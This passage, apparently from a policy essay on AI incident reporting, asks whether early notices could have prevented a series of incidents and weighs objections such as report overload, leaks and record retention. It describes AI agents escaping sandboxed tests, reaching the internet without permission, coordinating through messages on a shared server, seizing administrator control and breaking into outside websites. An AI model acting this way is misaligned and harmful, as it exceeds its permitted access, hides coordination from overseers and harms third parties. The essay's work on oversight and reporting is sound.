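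By 1 June, OpenAI could have reported that agents in training had accessed the internet without permission and were leaving one another messages on a shared server, though it might not have been able to explain how. By 2 July, it could have added that agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages through a server and using it to move around the network. Responders discovered only on 5 July that these agents had taken administrator control of that server, so OpenAI could not have included this in a 2 July report.

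Whether such a notice would have exposed the fault at Irregular depends on what developers were asked to check. If they had been asked to check their own package servers, nobody would have had a reason to look at Irregular's network. Anthropic found the open connection in July because it checked more broadly, looking for any case where Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed off. A notice requesting the same check from every developer would probably have exposed the fault.

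In July OpenAI learned of its models' second break-in eight days after announcing the first. At the same pace, a notice on 1 June would have brought that news to OpenAI on 9 June, 18 days before on-call staff advised that the hacking test could continue. They might have advised otherwise if they had known that an OpenAI model had already broken into a stranger's website. A notice on 2 July would have brought the news on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began.

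The assumption about pace is the weakest. Anthropic moved fast in July because a rival's agents had just broken into a real company and the incident was being widely discussed. A confidential message about notes on a server could easily have sat in someone's inbox. With no duty to check, a few people would most likely have read a notice sent on 1 June and found it interesting, without acting on it.

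The notice would also have come too late to prevent most of the break-ins at Irregular, which had probably happened by the end of May, but the victims could have changed their passwords about seven weeks sooner.

A warning might have prevented the most in the UK institute's test, which started on 25 July, 23 days after the later notice would have gone out. Because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, a question about leaks from sealed tests would not have revealed the danger. The notice would also have needed a question about what stops an agent with internet access from attacking outsiders, and who is watching. Having to answer that by a deadline would have made the institute reconsider its setup.

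In the Hugging Face case, no rival could have closed OpenAI's sandbox. A notice might still have helped indirectly, because someone senior would presumably have had to approve it. If one of the leaders who handled the compromise on 5 July had signed a notice in June, that leader would have known about the agents' message board. It is unclear whether they would then have cancelled the restart on 7 July.

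### Overload, leaks and reasons not to look

Report overload is the most common objection to covering near misses, and a duty to check reports makes the overload worse. As an invented example, suppose six developers each report 50 near misses a year. If each developer had to investigate every report from the other five, it would carry out 250 checks a year, or 1,500 across the group, and most would be a formality. If the central body required checks on only 12 of the 300 reports, each developer would have about ten a year. The remaining reports could go into a quarterly summary, in line with Arnold and Llerena's suggestion of periodic reporting. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed something similar for investigations, in which companies would log all incidents systematically and examine only the most serious in depth. The central body would still have to choose the right 12 reports,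 and would sometimes choose wrongly.

Reports can also help attackers, so a company should withhold the method until a fix is available. Pustozerova and colleagues raise two less obvious dangers. An attacker might break into a company to force it to publish a report that contains its secrets. The main remedy they propose is to separate the evidence a company keeps from the part it discloses. A competitor might also file false reports to uncover a real one. If the central body published totals only when at least five companies had reported the same type of failure, someone who filed four false reports could learn from the published total that a real one existed. This is easier to prevent among frontier developers, because there are so few that the central body can verify who is reporting.

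Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may test less rigorously if they have to disclose the results, which is the hardest objection to a reporting scheme. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid a report by skipping the test. A duty to check would also help, because a company that received a warning would have to look for the problem.

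A developer can search only the records it has kept. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. That rule applies to high-risk AI systems, and the same minimum for test records would have been too short for Anthropic's January break-in. Anyone who requires companies to search old records should first require them to keep those records longer, perhaps for two years.
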